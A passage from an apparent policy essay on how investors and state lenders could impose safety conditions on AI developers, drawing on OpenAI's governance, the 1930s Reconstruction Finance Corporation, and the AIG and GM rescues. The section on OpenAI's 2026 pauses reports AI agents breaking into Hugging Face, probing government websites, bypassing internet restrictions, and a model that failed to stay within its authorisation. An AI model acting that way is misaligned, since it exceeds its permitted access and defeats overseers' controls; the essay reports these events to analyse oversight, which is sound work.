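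Its directors might still decide against a halt. The Foundation pays for scientific research and for work to help society cope with AI, and $2.3 billion would fund a great deal of both. A sincere director could conclude that humanity gains more from the grants than from the delay. The rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should exclude this argument, since the Foundation is a shareholder, but nobody has tested that reading in court. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this makes little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. The change does give a director who wants to release the model a slightly stronger argument.

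The people on the two boards may matter more than the money. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so if the Foundation overruled that board, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were, but also that Altman chose the current board and that it probably won't "do anything crazy". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to exert control, whatever its exact reasons, and its failure supports Weissman's view more strongly than inaction would have.

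However, the OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then evaluated models for the US government. He will observe the company's board without a vote. In 2017 he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI, so the committee now has a member with the kind of expertise and concerns that Open Philanthropy had hoped to bring to the board, though this time no financier is known to have asked for him.

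If the committee did order a halt against the managers' wishes, employees and investors could try to reverse it as they did in 2023, but they would have a harder time. A delayed model gives people much less reason to resign than the dismissal of a popular chief executive. The committee could also cite a failed test as its reason, whereas the directors in 2023 explained very little. And California's attorney general could ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the memorandum, which OpenAI can't cancel without his consent. But Fried expects that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen their conditions. Investors could then weaken the committee just by offering OpenAI less money.

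### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back some of its work several times in 2026. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, according to Fortune (2026).

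The company's safety framework classes a model as critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against misuse on September 3, less than four weeks after the August announcement.

A longer interruption followed in late September, when OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). The Press Trust of India connected it to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access on September 20 (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September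 2026). Days later Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

So a developer that loses billions every quarter withheld a finished model because of a test result, which is what the six-month delay would require. These reports attribute the decision only to OpenAI. They don't establish whether the safety committee ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee could stop a release that the managers wanted.

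### What the investors asked for

During the same months, OpenAI was seeking money, at first hoping for at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November 6 it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Nairametrics. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* put the sum raised at $15 billion.

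The reports give reasons other than the pauses for OpenAI's lower price. Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*, which draws on Bloomberg, cites more cautious stock-market investors, the rising cost of infrastructure and possible limits on building data centres in the United States. It also says investors were discussing a lower valuation for Anthropic at the time. The pauses may have contributed too. Even so, the new valuation was 47% above the one in March, so investors were willing to pay much more for OpenAI after it had shelved a model than before.

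SoftBank joined the November round. The $30 billion it had promised in February would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its share to about 13%, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the last instalment on October 1, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-owned investment fund, had joined the March round. A group from the United Arab Emirates took part in November, but Nairametrics doesn't name its members, so it is unclear whether MGX was among them.

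The accounts of the round by Nairametrics, Sostav, Asianet Newsable and Interfax-Ukraine mention no investor asking for more or less caution on safety. Investors usually make such requests in private, so this is weak evidence that SoftBank and MGX made none. The public conditions are commercial. SoftBank's condition in 2025 was that OpenAI restructure. Amazon promised $50 billion for the round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Amazon's condition rewards OpenAI for going public or building a very powerful model, but not for passing safety tests. OpenAI has since postponed its public share sale.

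SoftBank has reason to care about OpenAI's share price. It borrowed the $10 billion it paid OpenAI in July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It judges how much debt it can carry by comparing that debt with the value of its holdings, and its 13% of OpenAI was worth about $160 billion in November. If a long delay cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth, SoftBank would lose $16 billion but owe its lenders just as much. A disaster would cost it far more, so it could rationally support or oppose a delay. MGX, a state fund in Abu Dhabi, has less reason to worry about a blackout in Ohio than the US government would if it accepted OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake.

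All these investors have more leverage over OpenAI than Anthropic's investors have over Anthropic. At the third-quarter rate, $15 billion covers about four months of OpenAI's operating losses. OpenAI has other money, including what remains of the $122 billion from March, but it will have to raise more from investors well before it completes its spending plans. It would seriously consider an offer of $10 billion from a fund that required an outside tester to pass its next model first.

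## The Reconstruction Finance Corporation and the American banks of the 1930s

In 1933, with the banking system close to collapse, a US government lender called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) began buying shares in banks. In return it asked for voting rights, regular reports and limits on what each bank paid its other shareholders. Within about two years it had invested in thousands of banks, roughly half of those in the country.

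### Why the first loans did little

Congress created the RFC in January 1932 and gave it $500 million. It could borrow several times that sum with a government guarantee, so its managers didn't have to keep asking Congress for money. At first the RFC only made loans. Most ran for less than six months and cost more than a loan from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Borrowers had to limit salaries and hand over good securities as collateral.

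A hypothetical bank shows why such a loan might not help. The bank owes its depositors $9 million. It owns $3 million of government bonds, and its loans would fetch $5 million in a hurried sale. If it closes today, the depositors get back $8 million.

Now suppose the RFC lends the bank $1 million and takes all $3 million of its bonds as collateral. The bank has $1 million in cash to pay withdrawals, but it can no longer sell the bonds to pay them. If the bank closes, the RFC gets its $1 million back first, and the depositors still get $8 million. If the RFC had bought $1 million of preferred stock instead, it would have ranked behind the depositors, so they would have got their full $9 million and the RFC would have lost its investment.

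In April 1932 the RFC lent the Reno National Bank about $1.1 million and took more than $3 million of its best securities as collateral. This left the bank unable to meet an emergency, according to *The Effects of Reconstruction Finance Corporation Assistance on Michigan's Banks' Survival* (Calomiris, Mason and colleagues, 2012).

A much larger loan, of $90 million, went to Central Republic, a Chicago bank that gave up banking despite the loan. Its chairman, Charles Dawes, had resigned as head of the RFC twenty days before the bank's directors met to discuss the emergency, according to Time. Many people suspected a favour, and Congress ordered the RFC to publish the names of its borrowers. Some recent research attributes banks' reluctance to borrow more to this publicity than to the collateral, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *US Reconstruction Finance Corporation*. Publicity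 may also have hurt the banks that did borrow, since depositors could take a name on the list as a warning.

### Votes, dividends and a deadline

In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days. On March 9 Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the RFC buy preferred stock in banks. The RFC published its conditions the same day.

| Subject | What the RFC required |
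|---|---|
| Votes | "Substantial voting rights" in all matters concerning the bank |
| Its own dividends | 5% a year at first, later 4% and then 3.5%, with missed payments carried forward |
| Other shareholders' dividends | Limits on what the bank could pay them |
| Repayment | A substantial part of profits set aside to buy back the RFC's stock |
| Information | Reports on operations and policies whenever the RFC asked |
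| General policy | "Understandings from time to time" between the bank and the RFC |

The RFC also restricted executive pay. It was strictest with insurance companies, which became eligible that June, and would not invest in an insurer that paid anyone $17,500 a year or more.

The RFC eventually put $1.17 billion into 7,389 banks and trust companies, though some are counted twice. The money was about a third of all the capital in American banks. Many states didn't allow their banks to issue preferred stock, so in those states the RFC bought notes that could absorb losses in a similar way.

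As a preferred shareholder, the RFC lost money if a bank failed but gained nothing extra if the bank did very well, so its interests were closer to a lender's than to an ordinary shareholder's.

Bankers were slow to accept the offer. They disliked the stock's voting rights and dividend, and feared that selling it to the government would make them look weak. After more than six months the RFC had paid out only $63 million. That September its chairman, Jesse Jones, told bankers at an American Bankers Association dinner that more than half of the banks represented there were insolvent.

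Banks probably accepted the RFC's money more because of a new law than because of Jones. Federal deposit insurance was due to start on January 1, 1934, and only solvent banks could join. An official would take control of any national bank that was still uninsured by July. The RFC's investments rose to $264 million by the end of 1933, and it approved more than 5,000 further applications in 1934. The RFC could insist on votes largely because another part of the government had made its money hard to refuse, and no law makes investors' money similarly hard for an AI developer to refuse.

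Once it had invested, the RFC could easily enforce small promises. Banks often paid the dividends they owed it 10 to 60 days late. When they asked for a lower rate of 3%, Jones offered it only to banks that paid on time. The bankers doubted that he meant it until he refused the lower rate to late payers. After that, they paid promptly. Sustainability-linked loans use the same method with much poorer results, but the RFC's task was easier because it only had to check a date, and paying on time costs a solvent bank almost nothing.

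All the promises the RFC enforced concerned prudent finance, and it could check most of them in a bank's accounts. It could see whether the bank had paid its dividend, set profits aside, and held enough sound assets to cover its debts. Judging whether an AI model is safe to release is much harder.

Even so, the RFC relaxed its standard under pressure. Its published policy was to invest only in banks whose sound assets equalled their debts, but Jones later wrote that 90% had been enough. In mid-December 1933, two weeks before deposit insurance was due to begin, more than 2,000 banks still fell short. The Treasury certified them as solvent after the RFC promised to make them so within six months. This may well have prevented another panic, but it also showed how easily officials can set aside a numerical limit when enforcing it would close 2,000 businesses at once.

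### The chairman of Continental Illinois

The RFC's most visible use of its power was at Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that had $630 million in deposits and was the fifth-largest in the country. Its share price had fallen from $98 in June 1933 to $24 that autumn. The bank agreed to sell $50 million of preferred stock. To cover its bad assets, it also planned to cut the stated value of its common stock from $75 million to $25 million, according to Time's *Double Blue Eagle*. Existing shareholders could buy the preferred stock first, and the RFC would take whatever they left. If the RFC took all of it, it would have $2 of stock for every $1 that the common shareholders had.

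Time reported that Jones, while persuading another large bank, National City, to sell stock, had given assurances that the government wouldn't make a nuisance of itself at shareholders' meetings.

In December, Continental's directors invited George Ranney, the vice chairman of an electricity company, to become chairman. The Federal Reserve Board approved. The bank also asked the RFC to approve him, although the RFC's published conditions gave it no specific right to approve a chairman. According to Time's *Banking Week*, the RFC never answered. It became obvious that the RFC wanted Walter Cummings, who ran the new deposit insurance agency, for the job. Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, resigned from the bank's board "in disgust", and Ranney asked the directors to stop considering him.

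The bank's officers were astonished when the Chicago Tribune reported that Cummings would get the job. Time took the news to mean that the government would force its own choice of officers on banks, contrary to repeated promises. Cummings became chairman and chief executive to represent what Time called the government's majority stock interest.

These reports don't mention a shareholder vote on the two candidates. The RFC seems to have got its way by not answering a letter, because the directors knew that it could outvote everyone else. Cummings's previous job had at least required him to care whether banks survived. But none of the published conditions obliged the RFC to choose someone with that background, and the bank's other owners could object only by selling their shares. Cummings remained chairman until 1959, according to the Society of Paper Money Collectors, by which time the RFC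 no longer existed.

### Comparing loans with stock

The economist Joseph Mason compared the RFC's loans with its purchases of preferred stock in a 2001 study of banks in the Federal Reserve's Chicago district. He found that the loans hadn't prevented failures and might have contributed to them, while the stock purchases had helped banks survive. He and Calomiris then tested this in Michigan, where a banking crisis in February 1933 helped set off the national one.

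Calomiris and colleagues collected the accounts of about 210 Michigan banks at the end of 1931 and matched them with the RFC's monthly reports. Before March 1933, 9 of the 94 banks that had borrowed from the RFC failed, and so did 8 of the 118 that hadn't. In the following 22 months, 4 of the 54 banks that sold preferred stock to the RFC failed, compared with 36 of the other 141.

The second comparison makes the stock look more effective than it was. Most of the 54 banks sold their stock in 1934, by which time 23 of the others had already failed and could not sell any. Among banks still in business at the start of 1934, 4 of the 54 that sold stock failed that year, compared with 13 of the 118 others, a much smaller gap.

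The RFC also chose whom to help. It avoided hopeless banks, and the strongest ones didn't need it, so simply comparing banks that received help with those that didn't can't separate the effect of the money from the quality of the banks. The researchers therefore looked for something that made a bank more likely to receive help but didn't otherwise affect its risk of failing. One candidate was the number of business ties it had to banks in New York and Chicago, because the RFC might favour a well-connected bank whose troubles could spread. They then estimated how much the help predicted by these ties changed a bank's chances of survival.

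They found that loans had no reliable effect on bank failures, but that preferred stock clearly reduced them. The Yale New Bagehot Project puts the reduction at 17 to 20%. Among the Michigan banks that survived, those that had sold stock lent much more afterwards than the others, although the Chicago study had found no such increase.

These results depend on the assumption that ties to New York and Chicago weren't linked to a bank's safety in some other way, for instance because better bankers had more of them. The study covers only members of the Federal Reserve, so it leaves out many small state banks. It also omits the National Bank of Detroit, a new bank for which the RFC supplied half of the capital. The RFC made the loans during a worsening panic, but it bought the stock after the government had closed the worst banks and around the time it began to insure deposits. Some of the difference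 in results between loans and stock may therefore be due to changes in conditions between 1932 and 1934.

The study is even weaker evidence about the value of control. It records whether a bank received money but not whether the RFC used its votes there. Calomiris and colleagues believe that the RFC's safeguards against abuse contributed to its success, but the extra capital might have saved the same banks even if the RFC had had no votes. The RFC chose its investments carefully. It lost only $13.7 million of the more than $1.2 billion it invested, and 206 of the banks later closed.

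### From rescuing banks to favouritism

Several features of the RFC helped keep its influence directed at its purpose in the 1930s. About thirty regional offices made most of the smaller decisions, and headquarters judged each manager by whether his office made a profit. Profit was a suitable measure because an investor in preferred stock makes money when banks stay solvent. Banks also had to set aside money to buy back the stock, so the RFC's power over them shrank as they recovered. Most of the New York banks had repaid the RFC by July 1934.

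It is less certain how much politics affected the RFC's decisions. Kroszner (1994), in *The Political Economy of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's Bail-out*, found that states with members on the House banking committee received more help. Mason later accounted for more factors and found no such pattern. Calomiris and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether bankers who personally knew the RFC's leaders did better, as people had suspected in Dawes's case.

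After the Second World War the RFC had no banking crisis to solve. Congress kept extending its life and let it lend to many kinds of business, invest in public projects and finance prefabricated houses, according to Financial History (2022). An official deciding whether to support an oil company or a house builder had no single standard comparable to a bank's solvency. Without one, officials have more room to follow personal preference, and applicants have more reason to hire somebody with connections.

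A Senate subcommittee under J. William Fulbright held hearings from June 1950 to May 1951, which the Senate Banking and Currency Committee published as *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1950). One of the subcommittee's reports dealt with a loan to the Texmass Petroleum Company. Another, on favouritism and influence, charted the relationships among a group of people that included three RFC directors. The senators found that reports of alleged influence named E. Merl Young more often than anyone else. He had connections in the Democratic National Committee, and his wife was a White House stenographer. Young denied everything, according to Time's *Turnabout*. Two of the senators added minority views to the final report, *Study of Reconstruction Finance Corporation and proposed amendment of RFC act* (1951).

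The RFC's independence may have contributed to the trouble. In the 1930s its managers could resist politicians partly because the RFC had its own money and only its own staff judged whether a loan was sound. Once its purpose became vaguer, the same freedom made favours easier to do and harder for outsiders to recognise. A state lender with safety conditions in its contracts would face a similar temptation whenever a developer with friends in government asked for a waiver. Publishing waivers, as in the model covenant, might not prevent such favours. The RFC had published its borrowers' names since 1932 and still faced the later accusations.

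In July 1953 Congress voted to close the RFC, and its lending ended that year. The Treasury, the Small Business Administration and other agencies took over what remained, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation's Murky History*. By the RFC's last day, June 30, 1957, all but two banks had repaid its investment.

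## The United States as lender and owner of AIG and General Motors

In September 2008, half a century after the RFC closed, the US government again became the main owner of a company it had rescued with a loan. The company was American International Group (AIG), an insurer that operated in about 140 countries. Within a year the government also owned most of the carmaker General Motors (GM). In both cases, the government removed the chief executive before it held any shares.

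### How a lender replaced AIG's chief executive

AIG's insurance businesses were profitable, but another division had sold credit default swaps, contracts that insured other financial firms against losses on mortgage investments. As house prices fell, AIG had to give those firms more and more cash as security. On Friday, September 12, it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By Monday it needed at least $75 billion, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt. Bankers from Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan tried overnight to arrange a private loan but failed, mainly because AIG seemed to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015).

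On Tuesday the New York Fed offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion at 12% interest in return for 79.9% of the company's equity. The Fed's governors kept the stake just below 80% because a larger one would have made the government AIG's controlling owner for accounting purposes, and the New York Fed would then probably have had to put AIG's debts on its own books.

Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, told AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that he had two hours to persuade his board and that he would no longer be running the company. (According to AIG's minutes, it was the Treasury Secretary who told him he would lose his job.) Eleven of the twelve directors voted for the loan. Two days later Edward Liddy, whom the government had chosen, took over.

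The government didn't receive its shares until March 2009, largely because insurance regulators in many places had rules about who could control an insurer. But it could already dismiss Willumstad in September 2008 because nobody else would lend AIG the money. Liddy later testified that the Federal Reserve was "the only game in town".

The loan contract preserved some of this power. AIG could borrow only while the New York Fed was reasonably satisfied with its corporate governance, and it had to make reasonable efforts to put together a satisfactory board, according to Claims Journal (2008). The New York Fed also kept staff inside AIG and sent representatives to its board meetings. A governance condition this broad could also apply to safety decisions. If Harrow's bank had to be satisfied with the company's governance before each payment, it could withhold the next one when managers ignored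 a failed test, even if the contract had no terms on testing. But the bank could also use such a vague condition to withhold money for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Three trustees with 77.9% of the votes

The New York Fed didn't want to vote AIG's shares because it also supervises banks and helps carry out monetary policy. Suppose AIG owed $10 billion to a bank that the New York Fed supervised. If AIG negotiated to repay less, the taxpayers who owned AIG would gain but the bank would become weaker, so an official responsible for both would have trouble deciding what to do.

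The New York Fed therefore created a trust to hold the shares for the benefit of the US Treasury. The trust had 77.9% of the votes, and the Treasury separately had the right to buy about 2% of AIG. The trustees were Jill Considine, a former director of the New York Fed; Chester Feldberg, who had worked there for 36 years; and Douglas Foshee, the head of an energy company, who also chaired the board of a regional Fed branch. None of them had a stake in AIG, but all three had ties to the Fed. The table lists the main terms of the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009).

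| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Choosing AIG's directors | The trustees decided, but couldn't pick anyone who had been a senior New York Fed or Treasury official in the past year |
| Running AIG | The trustees couldn't become directors or manage daily operations |
| Selling the shares | The trustees needed the New York Fed's approval |
| Appointing trustees | The New York Fed chose them after consulting the Treasury |
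| Removing trustees | The New York Fed could remove one whom it reasonably found untrustworthy or neglectful |
| Aim | The best interests of the Treasury, including a good price for the shares |

Like AIG's trust, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) lets people with no financial interest in the company elect its directors. But AIG's trustees had to pursue a financial goal, the Treasury's benefit, which under the trust agreement meant money paid into the government's general fund. The New York Fed added its non-binding view that running AIG without disrupting financial markets was consistent with maximising the value of the shares. This was the closest the agreement came to a safety purpose, and the trustees had no guidance for when the two aims conflicted. A trust that held a state's stake in an AI developer would have the same gap unless its founders said whether safety came before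 the share price.

In their first months, the trustees reviewed how AIG's board worked and looked for new directors. They relied mostly on the New York Fed's staff for information, to avoid the cost of hiring their own analysts. The trustees told Congress that they shouldn't become a "shadow board", because talented directors and managers would refuse to work under one (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009, *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust*).

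### The bonuses that AIG paid anyway

In mid-March 2009, less than two weeks after the trustees received the shares, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to employees of the division that had sold the swaps. The company had promised the bonuses in early 2008, months before the rescue, to persuade them to stay. Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary, objected, but Liddy replied that AIG was legally bound to pay. The House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, but the Senate never passed the bill. Some employees gave money back after a public outcry.

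An owner with nearly 80% of the votes can replace every director, but the new directors have to honour the contracts the old ones signed. If AIG had refused to pay, its employees could have sued. An owner of Harrow might have a similar problem if the company had promised a customer access to the new model by a certain date. The owner could still have the board order a six-month delay, but Harrow might have to compensate the customer.

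The New York Fed's best chance to stop the bonuses had been in September, when it could have made their cancellation a condition of the loan. The RFC had imposed its pay limits on insurers before it invested. By March the government had lent AIG far more than the original $85 billion, and letting the company fail would have cost taxpayers much more than $165 million, so Liddy could be fairly sure the government wouldn't cut AIG off over the bonuses.

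The trustees had more control over future pay. They told Congress in May that they shared its concern about the bonuses. They had asked Liddy for a new company-wide pay plan by the end of the year, with quarterly progress reports. A decision to release an AI model is more like the future pay plan than the old bonuses, because usually no contract forces a company to release a model that has failed a test.

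### Starr's lawsuit over the shares

AIG repaid the loan with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government sold its shares by December 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017). Starr had been one of AIG's largest shareholders before the rescue, and its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Starr sued the government in 2011, and more than 274,000 other shareholders joined.

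Starr argued mainly that section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed a loan with interest and collateral but gave the New York Fed no authority to take ownership. The section lets the central bank make emergency loans to borrowers who can't get credit elsewhere. In its 75-year history, the Fed had never demanded shares from any other borrower. Lawyers call it an illegal exaction when a government takes property without legal authority.

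Judge Thomas Wheeler agreed with Starr in 2015, after a 37-day trial. He wrote that a Federal Reserve Bank has no right to run a company just because it has lent that company a great deal of money. But he awarded Starr nothing, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless. The Federal Reserve (2015) insisted that its actions were legal and the terms appropriately tough.

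Whether Starr lost money depends on what AIG's rescue is compared with. Suppose Harrow is days from bankruptcy and a state lender demands 80% of its equity in return for a loan. The investor's 20% stake shrinks to 4%, which is worth $20 million when Harrow recovers and is eventually worth $500 million. She would have had nothing in a bankruptcy, so the rescue made her $20 million richer. But she would have had $100 million if the state had made the same loan without asking for shares, so by that comparison she lost $80 million. Wheeler compared the rescue with bankruptcy. He was uneasy about the result, because it meant that a government saving a company from bankruptcy could impose almost any terms without paying damages.

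The appeals court set aside his ruling in 2017, but it didn't decide whether the Fed could lawfully take the shares. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, which had issued the new shares and would have been the one to overpay for its loan. AIG's board had already refused to sue. Starr argued that shareholders could sue directly because the government had controlled AIG when it dictated the terms. The judges accepted, for the sake of argument, that the government had overwhelming bargaining power, but ruled that this didn't make it a controlling shareholder, because control requires a majority stake, an insider's position or actual direction of the company's business. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

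This ruling mostly favours a state-backed lender that wants safety conditions. The lender can bargain very hard before it lends without taking on a controlling shareholder's duties, although it could acquire them later by directing the business. Whether it may also demand shares depends on the law that created it. Congress explicitly allowed the RFC to buy bank stock in 1933, so a lender with a similar law wouldn't face Starr's argument. A lender without one might still get its shares, since the only party entitled to challenge the price would be a borrower that depended on the lender's money. The Fed is unlikely to repeat the AIG deal, because since 2010 section 13(3) has allowed only programmes open to many borrowers.

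### How the Treasury removed GM's chief executive

GM ran short of cash in the same crisis. In December 2008 the Treasury agreed to lend it $13.4 billion from the fund Congress had created to rescue banks. GM had to produce a recovery plan, and the Treasury could demand its money back if the plan wasn't good enough. In late March 2009 Steven Rattner, who led President Obama's task force on the car industry, asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step aside, and Wagoner resigned. Obama then rejected GM's plan and gave the company 60 days of funding to write a better one.

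The Treasury had a right to buy some GM shares at that point, but it owned none and had no vote. As at AIG, it could remove the chief executive because the company needed the Treasury's next payment. No AI developer depends this heavily on a single lender.

GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. In July a new company took over its better factories and brands, and the Treasury exchanged most of its loans for about 61% of that company. The Treasury provided about $50.2 billion in all and lost about $10.5 billion after counting the dividends and interest it received, according to Boekestein (2026), a student paper that draws on official figures.

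The administration announced that as an owner it might set conditions before investing, but afterwards it would stay out of daily management and vote only on basic matters such as the choice of directors and large transactions. It would also sell its shares as soon as practical. This policy was sensible because members of Congress were bound to ask the Treasury to save factories in their districts, and private investors would pay less for shares in a company run to please politicians. The Treasury's small team also knew much more about finance than about cars.

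The Treasury helped choose the new GM's board, and in December 2009 that board replaced Wagoner's successor, Fritz Henderson. People also disagreed about when the Treasury's conditions became interference. SIGTARP, the official watchdog for the rescue fund, examined one such dispute, over extra pension money for some workers at the parts maker Delphi, in *Treasury's Role in the Decision for GM To Provide Pension Payments* (2013).

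Engineering and recalls counted as daily management under the rule, so the Treasury would hear about a dangerous car only if GM's managers told the board and the board told the Treasury, or if the news became public.

### The ignition switch

GM had such a car throughout the period of public ownership. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, steering and braking became harder, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. This happened on GM's test track in 2004, when a driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM treated the stalling as a nuisance for customers rather than a safety problem.

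The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also had an early clue. After a Cobalt driver died in 2005, an investigation for NHTSA found that the front airbags hadn't inflated and that the ignition switch was in the "accessory" position (Fortune, 2015). The table compares what GM and NHTSA did with what the Treasury owned at the time.

| Date | GM | NHTSA | The Treasury |
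|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Looks into stalling and leaves the switch as it is | Records the failed airbags and the switch position after a fatal crash | No stake |
| 2006 | Strengthens the switch but keeps the old part number | | No stake |
| 2007 | Begins to track crashes in which airbags failed | Considers a formal investigation and decides against it | No stake |
| 2009 | Goes through bankruptcy | | Lender, then owner of 61% |
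| 2010 | Sells shares to the public | Looks at the airbag complaints again and decides against an investigation | 61%, then about a third |
| 2011–2013 | Investigates the airbag failures for more than two years | | Sells its last shares in December 2013 |
| February 2014 | Begins the recall | | No stake |

Because the switch kept the same part number when it was changed in 2006, GM's investigators couldn't see why later Cobalts had fewer of these crashes. Brooke Melton, a nurse, died in a Cobalt in Georgia in March 2010, when the Treasury owned 61% of GM. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for them discovered the change by taking apart the switch from her car and a newer one. GM took most of another year to order a recall.

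GM hired Anton Valukas, the chairman of a law firm that already worked for it, to find out what had gone wrong. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) describes 11 years of mistakes by engineers, lawyers and safety staff. One team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot (Insurance Journal, 2014). Valukas wrote that the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but he couldn't tell who had made the decisions (quoted in NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He concluded that top managers, including Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, had known few details. GM dismissed 15 employees.

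The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this account. In a letter to Valukas, it accused him of omitting documents showing that GM's most senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. It also said he had ignored the death and injury reports that carmakers must send to NHTSA, which in its view had revealed the problem as early as 2004. Valukas's firm had reason to please GM, so the objection deserves some weight.

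The Treasury probably didn't know about the defect on either account. If Valukas is right, the board had no information to pass on. If the Center for Auto Safety is right, senior managers had the information but didn't act on it, and the Treasury, under its own rule, wasn't asking. None of these accounts suggests that anyone timed the recall to suit the Treasury, although it looks suspicious that the recall came about two months after the Treasury's last sale. GM had been missing the defect for years before the government owned any of the company.

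The Treasury should have been a cautious owner, since the people at risk were U.S. citizens, but it had no way to learn about the danger. With 61% of the votes, it could have insisted on directors who demanded a list of every fatal crash in which the airbags had failed, along with the name of the person responsible for explaining each one. The directors could have done this without taking part in car design. They might still have missed the switch, because GM's own investigators were confused, but a board that kept asking would probably have made it harder for the committees to delay. An AI developer's engineers could likewise decide that a worrying test result was only a nuisance, and its owners would never hear of it. The model covenant therefore has the Tester report directly to the bank.

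GM set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. The fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015), and rejected more than 90% of the 4,343 claims. GM had originally counted 13 deaths. To pay people quickly, Feinberg's lawyers didn't carry out technical evaluations. Autoblog (2015) reports that another factor, such as drink or an unfastened seat belt, may have contributed in 61% of the accepted claims. Some of the 124 people might therefore have died even with a sound switch, while other families may have lacked the evidence to claim. The total also doesn't show how many people died while the government owned GM.

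The switch cost GM more than $2 billion, including a $900 million settlement with the Justice Department, according to Gulf Times. If the Treasury had kept its 61% stake, its share of that loss would have been about $1.2 billion. By selling in December 2013, it left the whole cost to later owners, just as a venture fund can sell its stake before a danger becomes known. The bankruptcy had already reduced the new GM's liability, because most claims from earlier crashes stayed with the old company, which had little left to pay them.

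### Whether the government favoured its own carmaker

From July 2009 to December 2013, the U.S. government owned part of GM while also regulating the safety of every car sold in the country. In August 2009, Sean McAlinden, an economist at the Center for Automotive Research, predicted that policy would favour GM and Chrysler because the government now had an interest in them (Diem, 2009, *Analyst Predicts U.S. Policy Makers Will Favor GM, Chrysler*).

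A government that owns a carmaker could be lenient towards it or harsh towards its competitors. Critics first accused the US government of being too harsh, in early 2010, when Toyota was recalling millions of cars that could accelerate unexpectedly. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, told a congressional committee that owners should stop driving the recalled cars, then tried to clarify the remark later that day. An article from the Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, took this as a sign that owning GM had compromised the government, but conceded that Toyota's faulty accelerators and brakes were legitimate safety issues. NHTSA fined Toyota nearly $49 million that year for recalling cars too slowly. It fined GM $35 million for the same failing in 2014, after the Treasury had sold its shares. NHTSA was therefore willing to punish GM once it knew of the delay, but the fines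 can't show what it would have done while the Treasury was still an owner.

In a survey at the time, described in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48% of Americans thought that the government's stakes in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating other carmakers. Only 25% believed officials were criticising Toyota to help GM, while 38% disagreed.

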